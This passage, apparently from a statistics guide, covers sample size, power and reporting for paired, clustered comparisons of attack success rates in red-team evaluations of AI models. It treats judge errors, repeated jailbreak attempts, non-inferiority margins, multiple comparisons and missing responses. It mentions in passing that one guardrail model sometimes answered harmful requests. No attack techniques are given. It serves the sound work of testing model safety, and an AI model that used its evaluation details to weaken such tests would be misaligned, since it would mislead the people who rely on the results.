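The best number of items per domain depends on how much work it takes to add a domain. At a correlation of ρ = 0.1, differences between domains and differences within them contribute equally to the variance when each domain has nine items. With more items than that, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the domains. If adding a domain takes as much work as writing c items, the most efficient design has about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) items in each domain, which is between nine and ten for c = 10. *The Essential Role of Pair Matching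 in Cluster-Randomized Experiments* (2009) found a similar pattern in plans based on a Mexican health insurance programme. Once each cluster had about 50 people, adding pairs of clusters raised power more than adding people. When the correlation is lower, clusters can be larger before this happens.

The check can also reveal that a plan is unworkable when the design effect does not. The fourth- and fifth-ranked models in Kotawala's MMLU-Pro comparison differ by 6.6 points. Detecting a gap of that size would take 432 independent questions, or 13,621 after the correction for clustering. That is only slightly more than the benchmark's 12,032, but it assumes that the extra questions come in new subjects of the same size. The minimum number of subjects is 432 times the correlation of 0.036, or about 16, and the benchmark has 14. If the subjects are a sample from a wider range, adding questions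 to those 14 would never be enough. This minimum is uncertain, however, because the correlation ranged from 0.021 to 0.044 when Kotawala resampled the subjects, which puts the minimum between 10 and 20.

When there are too few domains, Hemming and colleagues suggest accepting less power, a larger detectable difference, or some of both. With 11 items in each of the existing 20 domains, a comparison would have 80% power to detect a 10-point gap between A and B. Detecting a 3-point gap would take more than 120 domains. An evaluator of AI models can also treat the 20 domains as the only ones of interest, in which case 400 prompts give about 93% power.

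### Unequal domains and published methods

Domains of different sizes reduce power. The usual measure of how much they differ is the coefficient of variation, cv, which is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a study of stroke patients, uses this version of the design effect, in which m is now the average size:

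1 + ρ × [(cv² + 1)m − 1]

In the earlier example of ten domains with 30 items and ten with 10, cv is 0.5 and the design effect is 3.4, so power to compare A and B falls from 47% to 41%. The minimum number of domains is multiplied by cv² + 1, so it rises from about 30 to 38.

Lauer, Kleinman and Reich (2015) point out in *The Effect of Cluster Size Variability on Statistical Power in Cluster-Randomized Trials* that few studies allow for variation in cluster size when calculating power. This variation often matters little. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) report two recommendations in their review of 79 papers, *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials*. One is to ignore the variation when the coefficient of variation of cluster size is below 0.23, and the other is to add 11% more clusters to make up for the lost power in most cases.

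The 11% comes from work on statistical models that give each item in a large cluster less weight; a simple average over all items is less efficient. The comparison of A and B would need 44 domains if they were equal in size. With a cv of 0.5, it would need about 47 under the most efficient weighting, 49 if every domain had equal weight, and 52 if every item had equal weight. The choice of weights should still depend on the research question rather than on efficiency.

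Gonen (2004), in *Sample size and power for McNemar's test with clustered data*, gives two approximations for the power and sample size of a McNemar test of paired data that adjusts for clustering, and checks their accuracy by simulation. Gonen then uses the method to design a study of PET scans for detecting colorectal cancer that has spread, and examines how much the required sample size depends on the assumptions. McCarthy (2007), in *Assessment of Sample Size and Power*, also covers clustered matched pairs, with detailed examples.

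The calculation for A and B is a simpler approximation for such tests. It assumes that domains are equal in size and that an adjusted McNemar test has the same power as the ordinary test would have with the effective sample size. Like Gonen's approximations, it needs checking by simulation when there are few domains.

### Adding judge errors

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on both models, with independent errors, the number of independent items needed rises from 303 to 634, as the previous section showed. Multiplying 634 by the design effect of 2.9 would give 92 domains of 20 and a power of only 25% for the existing 400 items. This overstates the number of domains needed and understates the power, because the judge's errors are independent and do not cluster by domain.

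This overstates the loss, because independent judge errors also dilute the correlation within domains. A random mistake on one fraud prompt says nothing about the next, so such mistakes add variance to single items without making items in a domain more alike. The calculation has three steps:

1. Judge errors multiply the expected difference on each item by Youden's J, which is 0.85 here. The covariance between two items in the same domain therefore shrinks by 0.85², from 0.0136 to 0.0099.
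2. The variance of a single recorded difference grows from 0.136 to 0.208, because of the false discordant pairs.
3. The correlation of the recorded differences is 0.0099/0.208, or about 0.047, and the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.047, or 1.9.

The existing design therefore has a power of about 36%, and the comparison needs 61 domains of 20 rather than 92.

| | Power, 400 independent items | Power, 20 domains of 20 | Domains of 20 for 80% power |
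|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 90% | 47% | 44 |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 | 60% | 36% | 61 |

These judge errors don't change the minimum of about 30 domains. With enough items per domain, random errors average out, and the gap and the between-domain spread both end up 15% smaller. A better judge therefore helps less when clustering is the main problem. Having people check every recorded success increases power from 60% to 81% with independent items, but only from 36% to 44% with 20 domains.

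Pilot estimates have to use the same scoring as the planned evaluation. If the evaluation's own judge scores the pilot, the estimates of discordance and correlation already include the judge's errors, and correcting for those errors would count them twice. Combining the judge's discordance rate with a correlation from human labels wrongly gives 92 domains.

The dilution depends on the judge's errors being independent. If the judge misreads many of A's answers about chemical weapons but few of B's, the errors make the items in that domain more alike. They add to the variation between domains, which more items can't remove, and may also bias the overall gap.

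### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts reduce the noise from the randomness of single responses. Miller's sample-size formula separates this noise from the differences between items:

n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (ω² + σ²(A)/r(A) + σ²(B)/r(B)) / δ²

Here r(A) and r(B) are the numbers of attempts per item on each model. Each item has an underlying success rate on each model, and ω² is the variance across items of the difference between those two rates. The terms σ²(A) and σ²(B) are the average variances of a single result around the item's underlying rate on that model. More attempts per item shrink the contributions of σ²(A) and σ²(B) but leave ω² unchanged.

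In Miller's example, 198 questions have σ² of 1/6 for each model and ω² of 1/9. Increasing the number of samples per question from one to ten cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The value of ω² seems to be a slip, since the assumptions behind it give 1/12. With that value, the two effects would be about 12.9 and 6.8 points. Either way, even unlimited samples per question would not lower the minimum detectable effect much further. Ten times as many questions with one sample each would lower it more, to about 4.2 points, because new questions reduce every term of the variance.

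The first few repeat attempts help the most. In another example, for the score of a single model, Miller finds that two attempts per question reduce the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths, and that no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. The evaluator can stop adding attempts once the remaining noise is small compared with the variance between items.

When items are clustered, the domains form a third level. With r attempts per item on each model, the variance of the gap is

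Var(gap) = V(domain)/K + V(item)/(Km) + V(attempt)/(Kmr)

For A and B, V(domain) is 0.01364 and the three components add to 0.1364. Suppose half of that total is noise between attempts. The next table uses Miller's simpler formula, which gives a power of 48% instead of 47% for the clustered design with one attempt.

| Attempts per item | Power, 400 independent items | Power, 20 domains of 20 |
|---|---|---|
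| 1 | 90% | 48% |
| 2 | 96% | 51% |
| 5 | 99% | 54% |
| No limit | over 99% | 55% |

Five attempts on each of the 400 items make 2,000 attempts per model. The same number of attempts, made once per item across 100 domains of 20 items, would give about 99% power. Repeats are easy to add because nobody has to write new prompts, but they can't substitute for more domains.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI models that edit long programs, illustrates the problem with counting repeats as new items when planning a sample. A pilot suggested that the comparison of scores needed 55 pairs of results per model. The researchers ran each of 36 tasks 13 times, which made 468 pairs. The design effect within tasks ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At 12.4, the 468 pairs provide about as much information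 as 38 independent pairs, barely more than the number of tasks. The researchers acknowledge that their planned power no longer applies and that they did not use a calculation to set the number of tasks. For one model, the minimum detectable effect was 34.9 points, so the study could neither establish nor rule out an effect of 27.6 points.

To plan the number of attempts, the evaluator needs pilot data with several attempts per item, because the variation among attempts on the same item estimates the noise. Miller's appendix gives versions of ω² and the noise terms that allow for clustering and go into the same formula. Miller recommends estimating them from data with many attempts per item. With few attempts, the averages for each item still contain noise, so the estimate of ω² is too high unless the evaluator subtracts the variance due to noise.

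Evaluators sometimes reduce noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its responses are. Miller advises against this unless the study is about the lower temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, which removes the noise but triples the variance between questions. In another example, lowering the temperature raises the average score from 67% to 75%. Similarly, an attack that succeeds 30% of the time at the normal temperature could appear never to work at temperature zero.

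### Average success or at least one success

The average success rate over several attempts describes how often a single attempt works, while success in at least one of k attempts describes what a persistent attacker can achieve. The choice between them also affects power.

Suppose attacks on two other models never succeed on half of the items. On the other half, each attempt succeeds 40% of the time against the first model and 28% against the second, so the average success rates are 20% and 14%. With 400 independent items, one attempt per item gives about 71% power, and averaging ten attempts per item gives nearly 100%. But if an item counts as a success when any of its ten attempts succeeds, almost every vulnerable item counts as a success on both models. The rates become 49.7% and 48.1%, and power falls to somewhat under 60%.

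When attacks rarely work, combining several attempts per item can make a difference between models easier to detect. If every item has a success rate of 2% on one model and 1.4% on the other, a single attempt per item gives about 10% power. Counting an item as a success if any of ten attempts works raises the rates to 18.3% and 13.2%, and power to about 51%. Averaging the ten attempts instead gives similar power, 55%.

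If an item counts as a success when any attempt succeeds, more attempts give the judge more chances to record a false positive. With a specificity of 0.95 and independent errors, ten attempts on an item where the attack never succeeds have a 40% chance of producing at least one recorded success.

A stricter rule counts a prompt as successful only if it works on more than one attempt. In tests of several jailbreak attacks, this requirement lowered success rates by up to 30 percentage points. Because results can vary this much between attempts, a pilot with one attempt per item can't predict the discordance rate under a ten-attempt rule. The evaluator has to either run the pilot with the planned number of attempts or estimate how success rates vary across items and simulate the rule.

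### Checking the plan by simulation

The formulas assume roughly normal averages and treat each complication separately. A simulation can include all of them and apply the exact test that the evaluator plans to use. One simulated comparison of A and B goes as follows:

1. For each domain, draw two random effects, one for each model, from a normal distribution. Make them correlated, since a domain that is easy to attack on one model is usually easier on the other.
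2. For each item, draw two more correlated effects in the same way, to represent its own difficulty.
3. For each item and model, add the domain effect and the item effect to the model's overall level on the log-odds scale, and convert the sum to a probability of success.
4. Draw the planned number of attempts with that probability.
5. Apply the judge. Record a true success as a success with probability equal to the sensitivity, and a true failure as a success with probability 1 − specificity.
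6. Combine the attempts on each item by the planned rule, and subtract B's result from A's.
7. Run the planned test with domains as clusters, and note whether it finds a significant difference in the right direction.

Repeating this 10,000 times and taking the share of significant results in the right direction gives the power.

The evaluator first has to choose settings that produce realistic data. They can do this by simulating one very large evaluation, with one attempt per item and a perfect judge, and adjusting the settings until it reproduces the 20% and 14% success rates, the 14% discordance rate and the correlation of 0.1. Many combinations of settings will match these figures. The evaluator can narrow them down by using the pilot to estimate how much each model's success rate varies between domains and how often repeated attempts on an item agree.

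A second run should use models with equal average success rates, to check that the test finds a difference in about 5% of the simulated evaluations. The gap between the models must still vary between domains, because without that variation even an ordinary McNemar test would look valid.

The formulas provide a check on the simulation program. With 20 domains of 20 items, one attempt per item and a t-test on domain means, simulated power should be near 44% with a perfect judge and near 34% with the imperfect one. A very different result suggests that the code has a mistake or that the normal approximation is poor for these data.

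The precision of a simulated power estimate depends on the number of data sets simulated. *Empirical Power and Sample Size Calculations for Cluster-Randomized and Cluster-Randomized Crossover Studies* describes a planned trial with only eight employer health plans to randomise, and simulates 500 data sets for each combination of effect size and number of patients. If the true power is 80%, an estimate from 500 data sets has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Simulating 10,000 data sets would reduce this to 0.4 points.

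An evaluator with a large pilot can skip the first six steps and build each simulated evaluation by drawing whole domains from the pilot, with replacement. This method doesn't assume that effects are normally distributed, but it uses the gap observed in the pilot as the true gap, so the evaluator has to adjust the data so that the gap equals the smallest difference that matters. The simulated evaluations also can't include kinds of domains that the pilot lacked.

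Ready-made software may cover only part of this planning. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python package for comparing language models, with a function that calculates either power or the required number of items. Its default formula compares two separate proportions, so it ignores pairing and would give a requirement of more than 600 items to compare A and B. A simulation option links some items across the two models through shared difficulty, but Chandrahas describes this setting as simplified and its results as only indicative. Chandrahas does not describe either option as modelling domains, repeated attempts or judge errors. The package handles clusters in a separate function that calculates confidence intervals from finished results.

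The simulation option's setting is also called ρ, but it is the share of items whose results are linked across the two models, not the correlation within domains. The power of a paired test rises when the models share more item difficulty and falls when the differences between them are more correlated within domains. An evaluator who entered the intracluster correlation of 0.1 for this setting would therefore adjust the plan in the wrong direction.

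## Showing that a model is no worse, comparing many models, and reporting results

Developers who compress a model to make it cheaper to run, or train it for a new task, often want to show that attacks don't succeed more often than before. A test that finds no significant difference is common but weak evidence for this. With 100 independent items, McNemar's test misses the 6-point gap between A and B 64% of the time. With 400 items in 20 domains, a clustered test misses it more than half of the time. Treating a non-significant result as proof of equal safety would also reward very small evaluations, because they are the most likely to miss a real difference.

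### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test makes the developer prove that the new model is not much worse. Before seeing the results, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest increase in the attack success rate that would be acceptable. The null hypothesis is that the true increase is at least that large. To reject it, the evaluator calculates a confidence interval for the new model's rate minus the old one's and checks that the upper limit is below the margin. With a margin of 3 points, the possible results include these:

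| 95% interval for the increase, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2 to 1 | Non-inferior |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | Worse, but by less than the margin |
| −3 to 5 | Inconclusive |
| 4 to 9 | Worse by more than the margin |

An ordinary test would report "no significant difference" for both the first and the third.

*Beyond Point Estimates* gives a version of this test for two models on the same clustered data, with a cluster-robust standard error. Like other large-sample methods, it needs a small-sample correction when there are few domains.

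Suppose a new version of B has the same true attack success rate as the old one, and the two versions differ on 14% of items. For 80% power, the margin m has to be 2.8 standard errors above the true difference of zero, so the number of independent items is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ψ / m² = 7.85 × 0.14 / 0.03²

or about 1,220. This is also the number needed to detect a true 3-point gap, because the distance to be resolved is the same. At a design effect of 2.9, the requirement rises to about 3,540 items, or 177 domains of 20. The existing 400 items are far too few. Even if they were independent and the two versions tied exactly, the interval would extend 3.7 points either way. With 20 domains as clusters, it would extend 6.7 points.

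A discordance rate of 14% between two versions of one model is close to the median of 12% that *Certifying Compressed Language Models* found across 1,707 comparisons of models with their compressed copies. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of those comparisons, but in 128 of these the models still differed on individual items.

The number of items needed depends heavily on the true difference. If the new version is 1 point worse, only 2 points separate it from the margin, and the test needs about 2,750 independent items. If it is 1 point better, about 690 are enough.

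An equivalence test also has to rule out that the new model is better by more than the margin. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, this means checking that a 90% interval lies within the margins. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* gives 962 items for 80% power at a 3-point margin and 14% discordance, but its formula accounts for only one of the two tests. The chance of passing both with 962 items is about 60%, and reaching 80% power requires about 1,330.

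### Choosing a margin that means something

The margin should be based on how much harm a developer or regulator would tolerate. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of decision models, set a margin of 2 points in advance, but chose it because it was the smallest that its 2,000 items could resolve. The study acknowledges this and advises users to choose a smaller margin if wrong actions have serious consequences for them. A margin based on sample size guarantees that the evaluation can pass, whether or not the permitted difference is acceptable.

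*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gives a more substantive reason for its 5-point margin: 5 points is small compared with the 30 to 48 points separating the eight models it had grouped together from another group. The study tested all 28 pairs among those eight models, but it used a test for independent samples on 62 values per model, which loses power if the models answered the same questions.

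Absolute margins become too loose when attacks rarely succeed. A margin of three percentage points allows only a modest increase on a rate of 14%, but it would let a rate of 1% quadruple. For rare harms, a margin on the ratio of the two rates makes more sense, though it requires many more items.

Few developers state any margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), a safety study of speeding up a model by having a smaller one draft its text, did test against a margin. Besides McNemar's test, the researchers ran equivalence tests with a 3-point margin, and 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The two failures were on tests of general ability where the observed difference was exactly zero. The researchers attribute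 these failures to how the interval behaves at extreme rates.

Poor measurement makes it easier to pass a non-inferiority test. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on both models, a true increase of 3 points appears as 2.55 points in the recorded rates. With 1,220 independent items, the chance of wrongly declaring such a model non-inferior rises from 2.5% to about 5%. To prevent this, the evaluator can multiply the margin by the judge's J of 0.85. Judge error that differs between the models can be worse, because it can hide an increase completely.

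Weak attacks have a similar effect, because any two models will look equally safe if the attacks fail against both. Kaur recommends a positive control, a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour, to measure how often the procedure succeeds when it should. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate.

### A precedent from breast screening

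In Britain's breast screening programme, two people read each mammogram, and disagreements go to arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system could replace the second reader. The study assessed the same 45,602 women under both arrangements, so its design closely resembles a paired comparison of two models.

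The researchers set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance for both sensitivity and specificity. Pairs of readers made the arbitration decisions, so they treated the cases read by the same pair as a cluster and used Obuchowski's variance for the intervals and the non-inferiority test. Sensitivity was 48.0% with two human readers and 49.2% with the AI system, a difference of 1.2 points with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 3.2. The AI arrangement might be slightly worse, but a loss of 5 points is very unlikely. The interval implies a standard error of about 1 point, so a study this precise would still have had 80% power with a margin of about 3 points.

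The margin for specificity was less demanding than it looks. Two human readers wrongly recalled 3.5% of the women without cancer, so a 5-point margin would have allowed that rate to more than double. Specificity was slightly higher with the AI system. The researchers acknowledge that the study could have supported a smaller margin for specificity and suggest using different margins in future.

Warren and colleagues also planned to test for superiority if the first test succeeded. Testing in this order requires no further correction. Both tests can use the same interval, which must exclude the margin for the first test and zero for the second.

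The analysis treated the clusters as independent, but the pairs changed from session to session, so one reader could belong to several clusters.

### Comparing ten models

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally safe and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, on average about two pairs would appear to differ. The chance of at least one false positive would be about 63%, assuming the models' results were all equally correlated.

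The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, the threshold becomes 0.05/45, or 0.0011, so the observed gap must be at least 3.26 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The correction roughly doubles the number of independent items needed to detect the gap between A and B with 80% power, from 303 to about 650. With 400 independent items, it lowers power from 90% to 48%. With 400 clustered items and a design effect of 2.9, power falls to about 8%, and reaching 80% would take about 94 domains of 20 items each.

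Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guardrail models, which screen prompts for harmful requests. Each model classified the same 1,445 prompts, and Young used McNemar's test with a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0011. The most accurate model, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of prompts correctly, compared with 82.8% for WildGuard-7B. Young reports that Qwen3Guard-8B differed from every other model with p below 0.001.

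A reader can't check this from the accuracies alone. A gap of 2.5 points is a net difference of 36 prompts, so McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.001 only if the two models disagreed on at most about 120 prompts, or 8%. That is possible if they make very similar mistakes, but confirming it requires the number of discordant pairs.

The test treated the prompts as independent, although they came from five sources and fell into 21 categories. A strict threshold does not make up for ignoring clustering. With a design effect of 2.9, a gap that seems to be 3.26 standard errors from zero is actually 1.9 standard errors from zero, and each comparison has a false-positive rate of about 5.6% instead of 0.11%.

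*BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether models reveal dangerous biological information, accounts for both clustering and multiple comparisons. It averages results within each of 24 scenarios, flips the signs of the scenario differences to get a p-value for each of ten pairs of models, and adjusts the p-values by Holm's method.

With few clusters, a correction for multiple comparisons can make significance impossible. A sign-flip test needs at least 11 domains that all favour the same model to give a p-value below 0.0011. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* had only six tasks in each of its six size groups. The smallest possible p-value in a group was 0.031, or 0.19 after correction, so the study sensibly described those results without testing them.

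### Holm's method and false discoveries

Holm's method keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, as Bonferroni does, and never yields fewer significant differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

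False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of false positives among the differences that the evaluator declares. In the usual version, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 0.05 × i divided by the number of tests. The evaluator then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and declares that difference and all those before it. The following table applies the three methods to five invented p-values.

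| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | False-discovery threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni correction leaves one difference significant, Holm's method two, and false-discovery control four. Holm's method suits a published claim that one model is safer than another, because one mistake could mislead a buyer or regulator. False-discovery control is better for choosing which of many differences to investigate further, since a few false leads do little harm.

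Making fewer comparisons also reduces the number of items needed. An evaluator who only compares one new model with nine others runs nine tests instead of 45, and needs about 505 independent items instead of 650 to detect a 6-point gap. The evaluator has to choose the nine comparisons in advance. Picking the most interesting pair from the results and testing only that pair is equivalent to testing all 45 without a correction.

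### Exaggerated differences

Low power exaggerates the gaps that reach significance, and clustering makes the exaggeration worse. The table shows the average estimated gap among significant results in the right direction, calculated from the normal approximation.

| True gap | Design | Power | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 400 independent items | 90% | 6.4 points |
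| 6 points | 20 domains of 20 | 47% | 8.7 points |
| 3 points | 400 independent items | 36% | 4.9 points |
| 3 points | 20 domains of 20 | 15% | 7.9 points |

In the clustered design, an observed gap has to exceed about 6.2 points to be significant. Significant estimates are therefore similar whether the true gap is 3 points or 6, and a reader who sees only those estimates can't tell which it is.

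The exaggeration can also leave later studies underpowered. If an evaluator took the average significant estimate of 8.7 points as the true gap and planned a new evaluation with 80% power to detect it, the power to detect the actual 6-point gap would be only about 49%. Stricter thresholds make the exaggeration worse, so an estimate that is still significant after correction for 45 tests needs particular caution. Reporting every comparison with its interval, significant or not, prevents this selection of large estimates.

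### Power after the fact

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate "observed power", the power their study would have had if the true gap equalled the observed one. This adds no information, because it depends only on the p-value. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 gives an observed power of about 50%, 0.20 gives about 25%, and 0.50 gives about 10%. The calculation therefore makes every study with a non-significant result seem underpowered, even one with a million independent items and no true difference.

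The minimum detectable effect is more informative because it depends on the standard error rather than the observed gap. Suppose the clustered evaluation of A and B finds a gap of 2 points with a standard error of 3.1. Its minimum detectable effect is nearly 9 points, so the evaluation could easily have missed a gap of 6. The confidence interval, from about −4 to 8 points, shows this even more directly.

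*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports each null result with its minimum detectable effect and the smallest equivalence margin that the 90% interval would fit within. One replication found an effect of −0.08 standard deviations with a minimum detectable effect of 0.59, and the study calls this result inconclusive rather than null. It does not present margins calculated from the data as proof of equivalence, because any result would pass a margin chosen this way.

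Kaur's reporting template for red-team results includes a line for "observed power", defined there as power to detect a difference fixed in advance. That calculation is legitimate, unlike power computed from the observed difference, which has the same name but is uninformative.

### Responses missing for one model

Evaluations rarely produce a usable verdict for every item. Requests time out, filters block responses, and judges return text that a program can't interpret. The easiest solution is to keep only items with a verdict for both models. This is safe if the missing verdicts are a random subset, but they often aren't.

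Suppose attacks succeed on 80 of 400 items against each of two models, with 40 successes in common. The first model's provider runs a filter that blocks half of the successful responses and returns errors instead. Half of these 40 blocked items are shared successes. If the evaluator drops all 40, 360 items remain, with 20 successes only against the first model and 40 only against the second. The first model now looks 5.6 percentage points safer, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.01, although the models themselves are equally vulnerable.

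How to score a blocked response depends on what the evaluator wants to compare. If users can reach the model only through the filter, a blocked response is a failed attack, and the first system is 10 points safer. If the evaluator wants to compare the models themselves, they have to test without the filter or say that the results are unknown.

An unreadable verdict can be a sign of failure, so an evaluator who discards such outputs could be discarding the model's worst mistakes. In a test of different prompt formats, Young could not interpret 13% to 21% of the outputs from one guardrail model, Nemotron-Safety-8B. In the main evaluation, the same model sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it.

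Dropping items can also change what a comparison measures. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compares English requests with the same requests in other languages. Its paired tests of harm after a tool call include only the behaviours for which the model made the call in both languages. The tests therefore can't detect a difference on behaviours for which it made the call in only one language. The study examines those separately.

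Selection can happen before the evaluation starts. Kaur notes that the 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench left out items with highly sensitive keywords to suit commercial providers' filters. In the breast-screening study, the AI system couldn't process 8.7% of the women's images, for instance because of implants. Warren and colleagues defined these exclusions in advance, compared the excluded women with the rest, and counted the extra human readings the exclusions would require. The non-inferiority result still applies only to women whose images the system can read.

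If the cause was a technical fault unrelated to the content, the evaluator can repeat the requests. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, a software default had cut off long prompts, so some models never received their instructions. The researcher reran every affected combination of model and task under both conditions, which kept the pairs comparable. Answers that the program couldn't apply counted as errors because producing a usable answer was part of the task.

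The evaluator can calculate the gap twice, first counting all responses that remain missing as successes and then as failures. In the filter example, the gap ranges from zero to 10 points. This also shows how many responses can be missing without undermining a non-inferiority claim. If more than 3% are missing for the new model alone, the worst-case gap exceeds a 3-point margin even when the observed rates are equal.

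Narrower estimates require assumptions. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) studies a "doubly robust" estimator for missing human ratings and pairs it with a cluster-robust variance. The estimator predicts the result for every item, then corrects the predictions using the observed results, giving more weight to kinds of item whose results are often missing. In large samples, the estimate is correct if either the prediction model or the model of which results go missing is correct. The method assumes that, among items with the same recorded characteristics, whether a result is missing doesn't depend on the result itself. A filter that blocks harmful responses violates this assumption, so the two extreme calculations are safer in that case.

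### What a report must state

Readers can't reconstruct a paired, clustered comparison from two percentages. They need at least the following:

| Report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The paired table, as counts | It gives the gap and the discordance rate, and allows readers to rerun McNemar's test |
| The number of clusters and their sizes | They show how many independent units there are and whether a few dominate |
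| The intracluster correlation of the paired differences, with an interval | It gives the design effect and helps others plan |
| The confidence interval and the method behind it | The method shows whether the interval allows for clustering and for few clusters |
| Attempts per item and the rule for combining them | The attack success rate has no clear meaning without them |
| The judge's sensitivity and specificity on each model, with the number of human labels | Readers can check whether judge errors could have produced the gap |
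| Missing responses for each model and how the evaluator scored them | Readers can calculate the extreme cases |
| The margin or smallest important difference, and all comparisons made | They show what the evaluator decided in advance |

Most of this takes only a few lines. If the results for A and B matched the true shares exactly, the report could state that, with one attempt per item, attacks succeeded on both models for 40 items, only on A for 40, only on B for 16 and on neither for 304. The attack success rate would be 6 points higher on A. A t-test on the averages of 20 domains of 20 items would give a 95% interval from −0.6 to 12.6 points, so the results would neither establish a difference nor rule out a large one. The report would also give the intracluster correlation of the differences, 0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.23.

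Current practice falls well short of this. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures and found only one result that included both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* also asks evaluators to release the results for each item. Attack prompts and the models' responses may be too dangerous to publish, but evaluators can release a file that lists each item's anonymous identifier, domain and template, along with the verdict on each attempt against each model. With that file, readers can cluster by template instead of domain, apply a stricter margin, or check whether one domain produced the whole gap between models.
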